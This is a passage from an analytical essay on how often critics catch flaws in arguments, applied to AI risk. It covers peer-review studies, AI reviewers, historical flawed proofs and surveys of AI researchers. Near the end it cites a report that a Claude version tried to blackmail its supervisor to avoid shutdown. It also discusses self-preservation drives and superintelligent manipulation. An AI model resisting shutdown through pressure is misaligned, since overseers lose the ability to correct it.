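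Hardwicke and colleagues then took a random sample of 2,066 articles from 2018, all from journals that did accept criticism. About three years later, only 39 of them (1.9 percent) had a critique linked from their web page. Because journals don't always add such links, the researchers also counted the critiques among the items they sampled, and found about six for every 100 research articles. Clinical medicine had the most linked critiques, for 13 percent of articles, while 15 of the 22 fields had none. Only two of the 15 mathematics journals accepted critiques.

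The 1.9 percent figure allows a rough upper limit on the detection rate, but it is not the rate itself, because many of the uncriticized articles presumably had no serious flaw. If one article in ten has a serious flaw, and every critique correctly identified such a flaw, then 19 percent of flawed articles drew a linked critique. The higher count would raise this limit to 59 percent. The true figure is surely lower than either, since some critiques must have been mistaken or about something minor.

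Most of the critics read the work and said what seemed wrong with it, as critics of AI risk arguments usually do. Of the 58 linked critiques, 51 contained no new data or analysis, and 45 disputed how the authors had interpreted their results. The median length was 251 words. Authors who replied nearly always said that their conclusions stood.

Word limits and deadlines hinder critics of AI risk arguments less than critics of journal articles, because many AI risk arguments appear on websites where anyone can comment at any length, even years later. The low rates of published criticism in journals may therefore overstate how hard it is to publish an objection to an AI risk argument. Still, even in fields where finding errors is part of the job, nearly all articles go without published criticism, and hardly anyone takes that as proof that the articles are right.

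### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could in principle read every argument that qualified people have ignored. How much this would help depends on what share of errors they find and how many false alarms they raise.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of these errors. Only about 6 percent of the problems it reported were among the 91, so it reported about 15 other problems for every known error it found. Some of those may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but a person would have to check them all.

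*FLAWS* (2025), by Xi, Rao and colleagues, is closer to the experiments with medical reviewers. It used language models to insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims. GPT-5 did best at finding them. When allowed to point to ten passages in each paper, it included the right one 39 percent of the time.

False alarms are less common when the task is narrower. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look only for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 percent, though most of the mistakes were fairly minor.

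All three studies used models from 2025. The leading models have improved a lot since then, so they would probably find more flaws. But an error in a formula is easier to confirm than an error in a premise about future machines, and a reviewer of AI risk arguments also has to judge whether an objection works.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a reviewer endorsing a mistaken objection. The argument under review tries to derive a moral duty from facts alone. It says that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better objection is that the second premise hides a moral claim, because it implies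 that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the critic's objection overall ratings between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave it 0.9 and praised it as devastating.

### How far experts agree

Measuring how often reviewers find real flaws requires a way to tell when they have found one. This is easy when experimenters plant the errors, because they know where the errors are. The best available check for conceptual arguments is whether experts agree.

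Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate 52 criticisms of arguments. The topics were similar to those in the rest of the collection, which ranges from ethics to AI safety. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. On a scale from 0 to 1, their initial ratings differed from the final average by about 0.1, and their final ratings by about 0.06. Large disagreements remained over only three criticisms. Most of the other disagreements had arisen because raters read a text differently or had different views of how much detail a critic needs to supply. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critic's conclusion was true still largely agreed about how strong the criticism was.

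That is encouraging for anyone who wants a neutral judge to decide whether a rebuttal of an AI risk argument succeeds. However, the raters were a small group working from a shared rubric, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have agreed less. The collection had grown to 1,461 criticisms by the time Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). A judge's score on the index is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. In August 2026 the best models were still well below that.

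Experts agree much less when they judge which of two pieces of research is more worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals for experiments written by an AI model. The researchers first scored proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers who had compared the same proposals agreed on the better one 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance.

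After discussion, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 49 percent of the time, no more often than before. But agreement was 68 percent when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgments, keeping only those in which the two scores also differed by at least two points out of five. That left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77 percent of the time. A more direct comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83 percent. Both figures describe clear cases chosen after researchers had judged them, and would be much too high for typical cases.

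They also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. The most common reason, in 23 percent of cases, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. In another 21 percent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal.

Some of this disagreement comes from the set-up. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. And since one model wrote all the proposals, many may have been about equally good, in which case choosing at random would be reasonable. Choosing between proposals is also a different task from finding a false premise. Still, much of criticizing an AI risk argument is judging whether something that works in today's systems will carry over to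 later ones, and differences in that kind of judgment were the largest source of disagreement.

The best model in the August study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the benchmark's labels on 60 percent of the pairs, and the others were close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, when the two proposals answered different research questions. When they answered the same question, models tended to reward the proposal that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to. Two of the models that scored near chance, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so at least on this small test, progress in other areas has not made models reliable judges of research.

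An expert who glances at an AI risk argument and declares it sound or hopeless gives fairly little evidence either way. A panel that spends hours on particular objections can provide considerably stronger evidence.

### A range for one reviewer

Medical reviewers who returned a report found between a quarter and a third of the major errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers noticed only a fifth of the gaps in how trial reports described what was done.

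In some ways, medical papers should be easier to check than AI risk arguments. A reviewer of a drug trial knows to ask how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether enough patients took part, and specialists largely agree on which answers are bad. A reviewer of an argument about superhuman AI has no such checklist, and several of the premises concern machines that nobody can examine. A key word may also change meaning partway through the argument, and the author can dispute whether it did.

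But a medical reviewer usually cannot see the raw data, while a reader of an AI risk argument can generally see all of the reasoning. A determined critic of an AI risk argument can also spend months on it, whereas medical reviewers spent just under two hours on each paper in the one training trial that recorded their time.

Without a comparable experiment on AI risk arguments, any range for them is partly a guess. A cautious estimate is that a single careful reader has a 10 to 40 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. The upper end is a little above the best medical average, to allow for critics who take more time, and the lower end is well below the worst, to allow for the lack of agreed standards. Someone could narrow this range by planting a false step in an AI risk argument and sending it to people who usually review such arguments.

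The table applies the updating formula to an argument that starts with a 30 percent probability of being sound. It assumes that readers publish any flaw they find, never reject a sound argument, and find flaws independently of one another.

| Careful readers who found no flaw | Probability of soundness if each had a 10 percent chance | Probability of soundness if each had a 40 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
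| 1 | 32 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 42 percent | 85 percent |
| 20 | 78 percent | over 99 percent |

If one careful reader finds no flaw, the probability that the argument is sound changes little at any detection rate in the range. If five find none, the uncertainty about how good they are matters a great deal, because the argument is probably flawed at the low end of the range and probably sound at the high end.

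The assumption that readers would have published any flaw they found is reasonable for reviewers whose reports will appear whatever they say, but much too generous for volunteers. If only one in four readers who find a flaw publishes it and is heard, silence from five readers raises the probability that the argument is sound to between 33 and 42 percent.

The figures for 20 readers are the least trustworthy because they depend most on the readers being independent. If half of all flawed arguments contain a flaw that nobody in the group can see, the group's failure to find anything can raise the probability that an argument is sound from 30 percent to at most 46 percent, no matter how many readers there are or how carefully they work.

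## How long flawed arguments have stood

Five well-known arguments kept their standing for years after someone could have found the flaw, and in some cases after someone had. Critics ought to be much more likely than reviewers to find a flaw, since a reviewer usually spends a few hours on a paper, while a published argument stays open to criticism for decades.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

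According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879.

Kempe first showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He removed that country, coloured the rest of the map and put the country back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. If they used all four, he freed one by following an unbroken chain of, say, red and green countries outward from one neighbour and exchanging the two colours along it. This changed the neighbour's colour and kept the map correctly coloured.

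One swap is enough for a country with four neighbours. With five, Kempe sometimes made two at once. Suppose two neighbours are blue. He swapped blue and green in the chain from one of them, and blue and yellow in the chain from the other, so that neither was still blue. Either swap is harmless alone, but a green country in the first chain may border a yellow country in the second, and doing both swaps turns them both blue.

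Able people read Kempe's proof without noticing the error. Crilly's *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem* (2005) reports that the mathematician Arthur Cayley had encouraged Kempe to publish. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, a colleague named Story simplified the paper before it appeared, the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait wrote two papers on the theorem, and Kempe published two improved versions. Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* (2002) suggests that readers missed the error because Kempe wrote almost entirely in prose, and his 16 diagrams were simple and mostly illustrated definitions, with none showing the method at work on a complicated map.

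In 1890, 11 years after Kempe published his proof, Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which the double swap fails. According to MacTutor, Kempe himself reported the mistake to the London Mathematical Society and admitted that he could not repair it. In 1896 Charles de la Vallée Poussin pointed out the same mistake, apparently without knowing about Heawood's work.

The theorem itself is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a method that still used Kempe's chains.

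### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that unknown properties, called hidden variables, fixed each result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann offered a proof that no hidden-variable theory could fit the structure of quantum mechanics.

In quantum mechanics, the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure both quantities at once. The central step in von Neumann's argument was to assume that this would also hold among systems with identical hidden variables. But such systems would all give the same result when the same quantity was measured, so each average would equal that result, and the result for the sum would have to equal the sum of the two individual results.

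Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables assumes that the hidden value of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their hidden values in each individual case. Hidden values often can't meet this condition. In suitable units, an electron's spin along any direction is either 1 or −1. For two directions at right angles, measuring the sum of the spins gives about 1.41 or −1.41, but two numbers that are each 1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. If the assumption is right, hidden variables are therefore impossible. But measuring the sum takes a separate experiment with the apparatus at a third angle, and its result need not equal the sum of the other two results in each case, as long as the averages add up over all cases.

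Grete Hermann, a philosopher trained in mathematics, published this objection in 1935. Mermin and Schack recount in *Homer nodded* (2018) that John Bell made it again in 1966 without knowing of her work. In the meantime, physicists almost completely ignored her and kept citing the proof, according to *Grete Hermann* (2008). David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, and Bell later recalled that he had seen the impossible done. In *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (1993), Mermin wondered whether the people who appealed to the proof had ever studied it.

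Dieks (2018) argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that this history is unfair. He says von Neumann claimed to exclude only hidden-variable theories that represent physical quantities in the way quantum mechanics does, not all such theories. On this reading, the assumption about averages defines what the sum of two quantities means, so it cannot be false. Dieks adds that leading physicists in the 1950s understood the result correctly. They noted that measurements in Bohm's theory do not generally reveal properties the particles already had, which is consistent with von Neumann's proof.

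Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum, so the assumption about averages is a further claim that a hidden-variable theory can reject without contradicting quantum mechanics. They seem right about the logic. Dieks has good evidence that von Neumann stated his aim cautiously, but von Neumann also wrote that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for hidden variables to exist. Even if Dieks is right about the proof, many people cited it for a stronger conclusion than it supports, and that stronger argument stood for 34 years.

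Dieks also suggests that Hermann remained obscure because she did not argue in a way likely to catch physicists' attention. The historian Max Jammer brought her paper back to notice in 1974.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the Earth's age from its heat. He assumed that it had begun as a uniformly hot body and had been cooling by conduction ever since, like a brick taken out of a kiln. Rock gets hotter with depth, and as the cooled outer layer thickens, the rise in temperature becomes more gradual. The present rate of increase therefore reveals how long the cooling has lasted:

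t = T² / (πκG²)

Here t is the Earth's age, T is the initial temperature above that of the surface, G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth, and κ is a measure of how fast heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T to be about 3,900 degrees Celsius and G about one degree every 27 metres, which gives 98 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years and later favoured the low end.

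The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. At that age, according to Kelvin's formula, the temperature should rise with depth only about a seventh as fast as it does.

*John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) describes how Kelvin held to his estimate for more than 50 years against nearly unanimous opposition from geologists. The geologists had good reasons to doubt his conclusion, since they thought rocks and landscapes needed far longer to form. But the mathematics was correct, and they could not say which step of his argument was wrong.

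In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, challenged Kelvin's assumption that heat moves through the deep Earth no more easily than through rock at the surface. If hot material circulates inside the Earth, it carries heat upward and keeps the outer layer from thickening. The temperature near the surface can then rise steeply with depth even if the planet is very old. Tait, who had earlier missed Kempe's mistake, asked Perry what grounds he had for supposing that the interior conducts heat better. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* says that Perry failed to convince the establishment of his day.

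Scientists rejected Kelvin's estimate early in the twentieth century for a different reason, after they began to date rocks by their radioactivity. Many people then wrongly attributed his mistake to the heat from radioactivity, which he had not known about. England and colleagues show that adding the known radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation still gives far too young an Earth. The false explanation lasted even longer than Kelvin's argument had. Once everyone knew that his conclusion was false, few people had a reason to check which premise was wrong.

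### Knowledge as justified true belief

Many philosophers have said that a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. Edmund Gettier gave two counterexamples in his three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963).

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he does not seem to know it.

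Within a few years of Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers accepted that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief fails, and they have been trying to repair it ever since. A reader needs only a minute to follow Gettier's counterexample, and his lack of a reputation didn't stop philosophers from accepting it.

It is doubtful that the definition had been orthodox since Plato, as is usually said. If it had been, this would be the longest-lived of the five errors by more than two thousand years. Gettier attributed versions of the definition to two books of the 1950s, by A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm, and said only that Plato seemed to consider it in one dialogue and perhaps accept it in another. In *Warrant* (1993), Alvin Plantinga reported finding few explicit statements of it from before 1963. In *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* (2015), Julien Dutant argues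 that earlier philosophers mostly had a stricter idea of knowledge, which required grounds that could not mislead. Smith's evidence would not have met that standard, so his case would not have been a counterexample to their view.

If they are right, the modern definition had stood for about seven years. It is worth checking whether anyone held the view in the same form throughout before treating a long record as evidence.

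Bertrand Russell had already published a similar example in 1948, however. He described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Russell's point was that a true belief need not be knowledge. The man's belief is arguably justified too, but Russell did not use the example against the definition that Gettier later attacked.

### The 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses

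The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms courses takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, and used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard too.

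The main evidence for the hypotheses was that they had survived attempts to refute them. About two years before they were refuted, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing them. He published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His first reason was that many people had worked on 3SUM without success. He regretted that he had no theorem to add, and his only other reason was his own opinion.

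Decades of serious searching had sped up both methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. In *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu had turned to versions for real numbers, which seemed even safer. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues still called the 3SUM hypothesis a long-standing barrier in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

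Eight months later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses and their real-number versions. The new exponents for whole numbers are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

These improvements are tiny. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. These figures also leave out the new method's hidden constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous and which keep the old methods faster in practice. The hypotheses were false as stated, but a programmer who had relied on them would have lost nothing in practice. Gasarch suggested replacing them with a weaker hypothesis, that no method for 3SUM has an exponent below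 1.5, "at least until AI gives" one.

An Anthropic employee had set an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it came up with the algorithm instead, without human input along the way. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended it. The method adapts a 1982 algorithm by Don Coppersmith for multiplying large tables of numbers. Coppersmith's algorithm fills in the whole table of answers, while the new one skips work that contributes only to unneeded answers. Other researchers had already proved that a fast method for this task would give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, and had taken this as a sign that the task must be hard.

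Everything needed for the refutation had therefore already been published. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed, and a student's notes on some of those attempts had sat unused since 2023. After the refutation, Vassilevska Williams gave the notes and Coppersmith's paper to two publicly available AI models. Each refuted a related set of conjectures in less than half an hour, which left only a short step to 3SUM. Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three tries.

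Claude also verified the main theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so specialists did not have to take the result on trust. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

### The cases that did not fail

All five arguments are famous because they failed, so they are not evidence of how often long-lived arguments fail. Suppose mathematicians accept 1,000 proofs, 50 of them flawed, and each flaw has a 10 percent chance of being found each year. After 11 years, about 16 flawed proofs are still accepted, and 98 percent of all the proofs still accepted are sound. If 500 of the proofs had been flawed, only 76 percent of those still accepted would be sound. A historian could pick five striking errors in either case, and the two collections would look much the same.

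The choice of cases also distorts the delays, because histories seldom include errors caught within a week and cannot include errors nobody has caught. The cases do show that flawed arguments can survive decades of expert attention, so an argument's age alone does not guarantee a high chance that critics would have found a flaw.

A better sample would start with accepted arguments and follow them over time. John Ioannidis did this for medicine in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005). He took 45 very highly cited studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted seven of them, found weaker effects than another seven had claimed, and confirmed 20. The remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged. Of the 34 retested studies, 41 percent were wrong or exaggerated. If the same share applied to the other 11, four or five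 of them would also be wrong or exaggerated.

No comparable count seems to exist for mathematics. Published corrections can't replace one, because few of the mathematics journals that Hardwicke and colleagues surveyed accept critiques. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that mathematics has no replication crisis but does have long, specialized proofs that few qualified referees are willing to check carefully. Researchers could eventually estimate how many published proofs are flawed by running proof-checking programs on a random sample.

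Gasarch's old note is a small but useful sample because he listed his beliefs before he knew how they would turn out. Besides the 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses, it contained P ≠ NP, which is still open, and the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the minimum time any method needs to solve a standard logic problem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 too. Three of the four beliefs had failed. But Gasarch published the note because of the failures, and four conjectures from one field are weak evidence about arguments in general.

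Another conjecture with a similar record turned out to be true. The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed in 2002, concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow named it alongside a stronger form of the exponential time hypothesis and thought that nobody was likely to disprove such assumptions soon. Ten years later, the Unique Games Conjecture was proved and the other assumption was refuted. Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January 2026 he still expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, but it took seven months.

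The best comparison for Kempe's proof is Appel and Haken's, which replaced it. They reduced the four-colour problem to around 1,500 arrangements of countries and used 1,200 hours of computer time on the details. Some mathematicians distrusted the proof because nobody could check it by hand. Eleven years later it was still standing, as Kempe's had been just before Heawood's paper, and it has now stood for 50 years.

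People had checked Appel and Haken's proof differently. Other researchers independently repeated the computations, and Appel and Haken could repair the errors found in the details. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof-checking program to verify a later version of the proof, including its computations. Someone who knew only how long each proof had lasted could not have told which was sound, but asking whether anybody had run the method on difficult maps would have given them a reason to prefer Appel and Haken's.

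### Quick and slow discoveries

| Argument | Time until someone published the flaw | Time until most specialists rejected the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof (1879) | 11 years | 11 years |
| Von Neumann's proof, as usually cited (1932) | 3 years | 34 years or more |
| Kelvin's estimate (1862) | 33 years | Roughly 50 years, on other evidence |
| Justified true belief (1950s versions) | About 7 years | A few years more |
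| 3SUM hypothesis (1995) | 31 years | 31 years |

Independent users help to expose a flaw only if their work depends on the flawed step. Anyone who had used Kempe's method to colour enough complicated maps would have found one where it failed, but nobody needed to. Physicists who cited von Neumann's proof used only its conclusion that hidden variables are impossible, which discourages the research that might show otherwise. The 3SUM hypothesis had many users with strong incentives to disprove it, but it still lasted 31 years because a faster algorithm was hard to find.

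How hard a criticism was to check seems to have mattered more once someone had found the flaw. Heawood had a map, Gettier had a story, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had an algorithm, and a sceptical specialist could test each of these without trusting its source. Hermann and Perry had shown only that an assumption might be false, so a reader who found the assumption natural could follow the reasoning and keep their original view, as Tait did.

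A critic's standing may matter less when others can examine a counterexample for themselves. It made little difference that Heawood was an obscure lecturer and Kempe a Fellow of the Royal Society, or, in another case, that an AI model had found the algorithm. Lack of standing probably did hurt Hermann, who was writing as a philosopher, and Perry, whose opponent was president of the Royal Society. Bell was a physicist writing for physicists, and he offered an improved theorem along with his criticism. Five cases are too few to separate these causes. Bohm's theory is also a partial exception, since physicists could examine it and still disagree about whether it contradicted von Neumann.

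Most objections to AI risk arguments resemble Perry's. Grace's remark about computer-generated faces gives a reason to doubt that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous, but she cannot build a superhuman AI with slightly wrong values to show that it is harmless. Objections to the coherence argument should be easier to check, because that argument relies on theorems. A decisive objection to one of the other arguments may already have been published and persuaded almost no one, so finding out whether those arguments have survived requires reading the neglected criticisms as well as the famous ones.

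## Who has read the AI risk arguments and who has answered them

Nobody seems to have counted the qualified people who have read the AI risk arguments, but a survey of AI researchers gives a rough idea of how well they know the subject.

### What AI researchers know

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. The sample also included AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts.

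| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests) | 47 percent | 33 percent |
| Scalable oversight (keeping control of systems more capable than people) | 23 percent | 58 percent |
| Instrumental convergence | 21 percent | 63 percent |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 8 percent | 77 percent |

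Field writes in the abstract that 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who knew it at least fairly well, about 23 people. Some of them may have known the term without checking the argument. Other respondents may have thought about the idea without knowing its name, since 51 percent of all respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, in which case these concepts are even less familiar to AI researchers in general.

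Respondents who knew the concepts tended to worry more. Fifteen percent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

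Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the research vocabulary, and many who don't worry drop out before learning it. So scepticism could correlate with unfamiliarity even if reading the research never changed anyone's mind.

The safety researchers may also account for much of the link. They made up only 9 percent of the sample, but their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for the academics. Suppose the safety researchers' familiarity with instrumental convergence was also 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's. These group differences would produce a correlation of about −0.18 between familiarity and agreement, even if the two were unrelated within each group.

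Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other dangerous technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on opinions. However, only 87 people reached the questions that followed, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. People also don't learn much from a passage that takes five minutes to read.

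A better experiment would be to pay several hundred researchers to read for 20 hours. A randomly chosen half would read the AI risk arguments and the best criticisms of them, and the rest would read about something unrelated. If learning about AI risk makes people more worried, the first group should be more worried than the second a year later. If instead worried people tend to learn more about it, the two groups should be about equally worried, but people who were worried at the start should be more likely to keep reading after the payments stop. Even a clear result would show only that the arguments are persuasive, not that they are sound.

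### Sceptics within effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It has supported much of the work on AI risk, so its members are more likely than most people to have come across the arguments.

*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 effective altruists who doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought the movement overrated the problem. Trötzmüller had advertised for sceptics, so the interviews don't show how common such doubts are. Sixty percent of the interviewees had spent 50 hours or less reading, talking or thinking about AI safety, and 15 percent had spent 150 hours or more.

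Trötzmüller grouped the objections by theme but did not count how many people raised each one. Some interviewees expected AI to remain a tool under human supervision, or thought its operators could switch it off. Others said that current methods lack something essential to intelligence, or that a machine trying to take over would need money and human helpers, and somebody would notice. At least two of these objections seem common. In Field's survey, 37 percent of respondents agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn them off.

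There is also no count of how many interviewees had come across the standard replies. Trötzmüller says some sceptics he had talked to reasoned well, while others relied on arguments that had been convincingly refuted in sources they had never seen. But he already believed the risk was substantial, and a sceptic might have found fewer of the refutations convincing.

The standard reply to the objection that we could switch AI off appeals to instrumental convergence. One interviewee answered that a model learns only from its training, so if training never penalizes a shutdown, the model cannot come to plan to avoid one. This was a real attempt to refute a premise, but later evidence counts against it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite a report that a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent its own shutdown.

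Some sceptics had probably never seen the strongest version of the case for AI risk. One interviewee was tired of reading short stories by Yudkowsky and wanted technical detail. A reader of the interviews replied that people don't usually recommend the most rigorous sources, such as Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and that sceptics are unlikely to read more than 100 pages. Even a good objection to a short story may leave the longer argument untested.

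### What scholars have published

Critics of the case for AI risk often make their points in interviews and opinion pieces. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write that hardly any scholarly publications argue systematically against that case, and they name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. To fill the gap, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues took three objections from the popular media, set out the premises and assessed each argument.

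The Distraction Argument holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it does. Politicians have continued to legislate on present harms such as deepfakes, and public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so society should work on those failings and has little need to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers working separately might collectively create a danger even if none of them is at fault. A defender could call the researchers' lack of coordination a failing too, but then every harm from technology would involve human failings and the premise would be uninformative.

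According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, starting with the decision not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would help much, because a superintelligent system could manipulate people and find its own resources.

Only the argument about checkpoints directly contradicts the claim that a dangerous AI would cause a catastrophe. The Distraction Argument could be sound even if every premise in Grace's outline were true. If these are the most popular objections, much of the public criticism has not tested those premises. Sceptics might also have constructed stronger versions of these objections. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

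Scholarly criticism is less scarce if it includes work on single premises, such as philosophers' papers on instrumental convergence. The journal *Philosophy of AI* also printed four commentaries on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about "AI survival stories", along with their reply. The article considers four ways humanity might survive powerful AI, and defines the risk as the chance that all four fail. Technical progress could stall, governments could ban further development, researchers could align AI with human values, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

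Two of the commentaries gave reasons to think the risk is lower. Rory Svarc argued that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, just as nations with conflicting goals coexist. Cappelen and colleagues were sympathetic, but replied that nations deter one another and that people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They added that instrumental convergence only had to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. This claim is much weaker than the one the argument for catastrophe needs.

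Leonard Dung objected that the article might have missed some ways to survive, such as well-behaved AI systems restraining dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this possibility and accepted that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, though they doubt that the bound is far too high. If each of the four original ways had a 20 percent chance of working when the others have failed, the risk would be 41 percent, and a fifth way with the same chance would lower it to 33 percent.

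The other two commentaries did not dispute the danger. Kate Vredenburgh pointed out that AI might leave people alive but permanently badly off, an outcome the article had not counted as an existential catastrophe. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred discussed whether unrest over automation could lead to a ban on AI development. A reader who counted all four commentaries as failed attempts at refutation would overestimate how much the article had been tested.

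Critics and defenders seldom answer each other this directly. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* had said about AI risk and compare the reasoning of optimists and pessimists, including people who had never debated each other. In disputes over existential risk, about 40 percent of the basic disagreements were about causes and effects, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts and 11 percent about values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, expects AI to advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible and that humanity would get no second chance.

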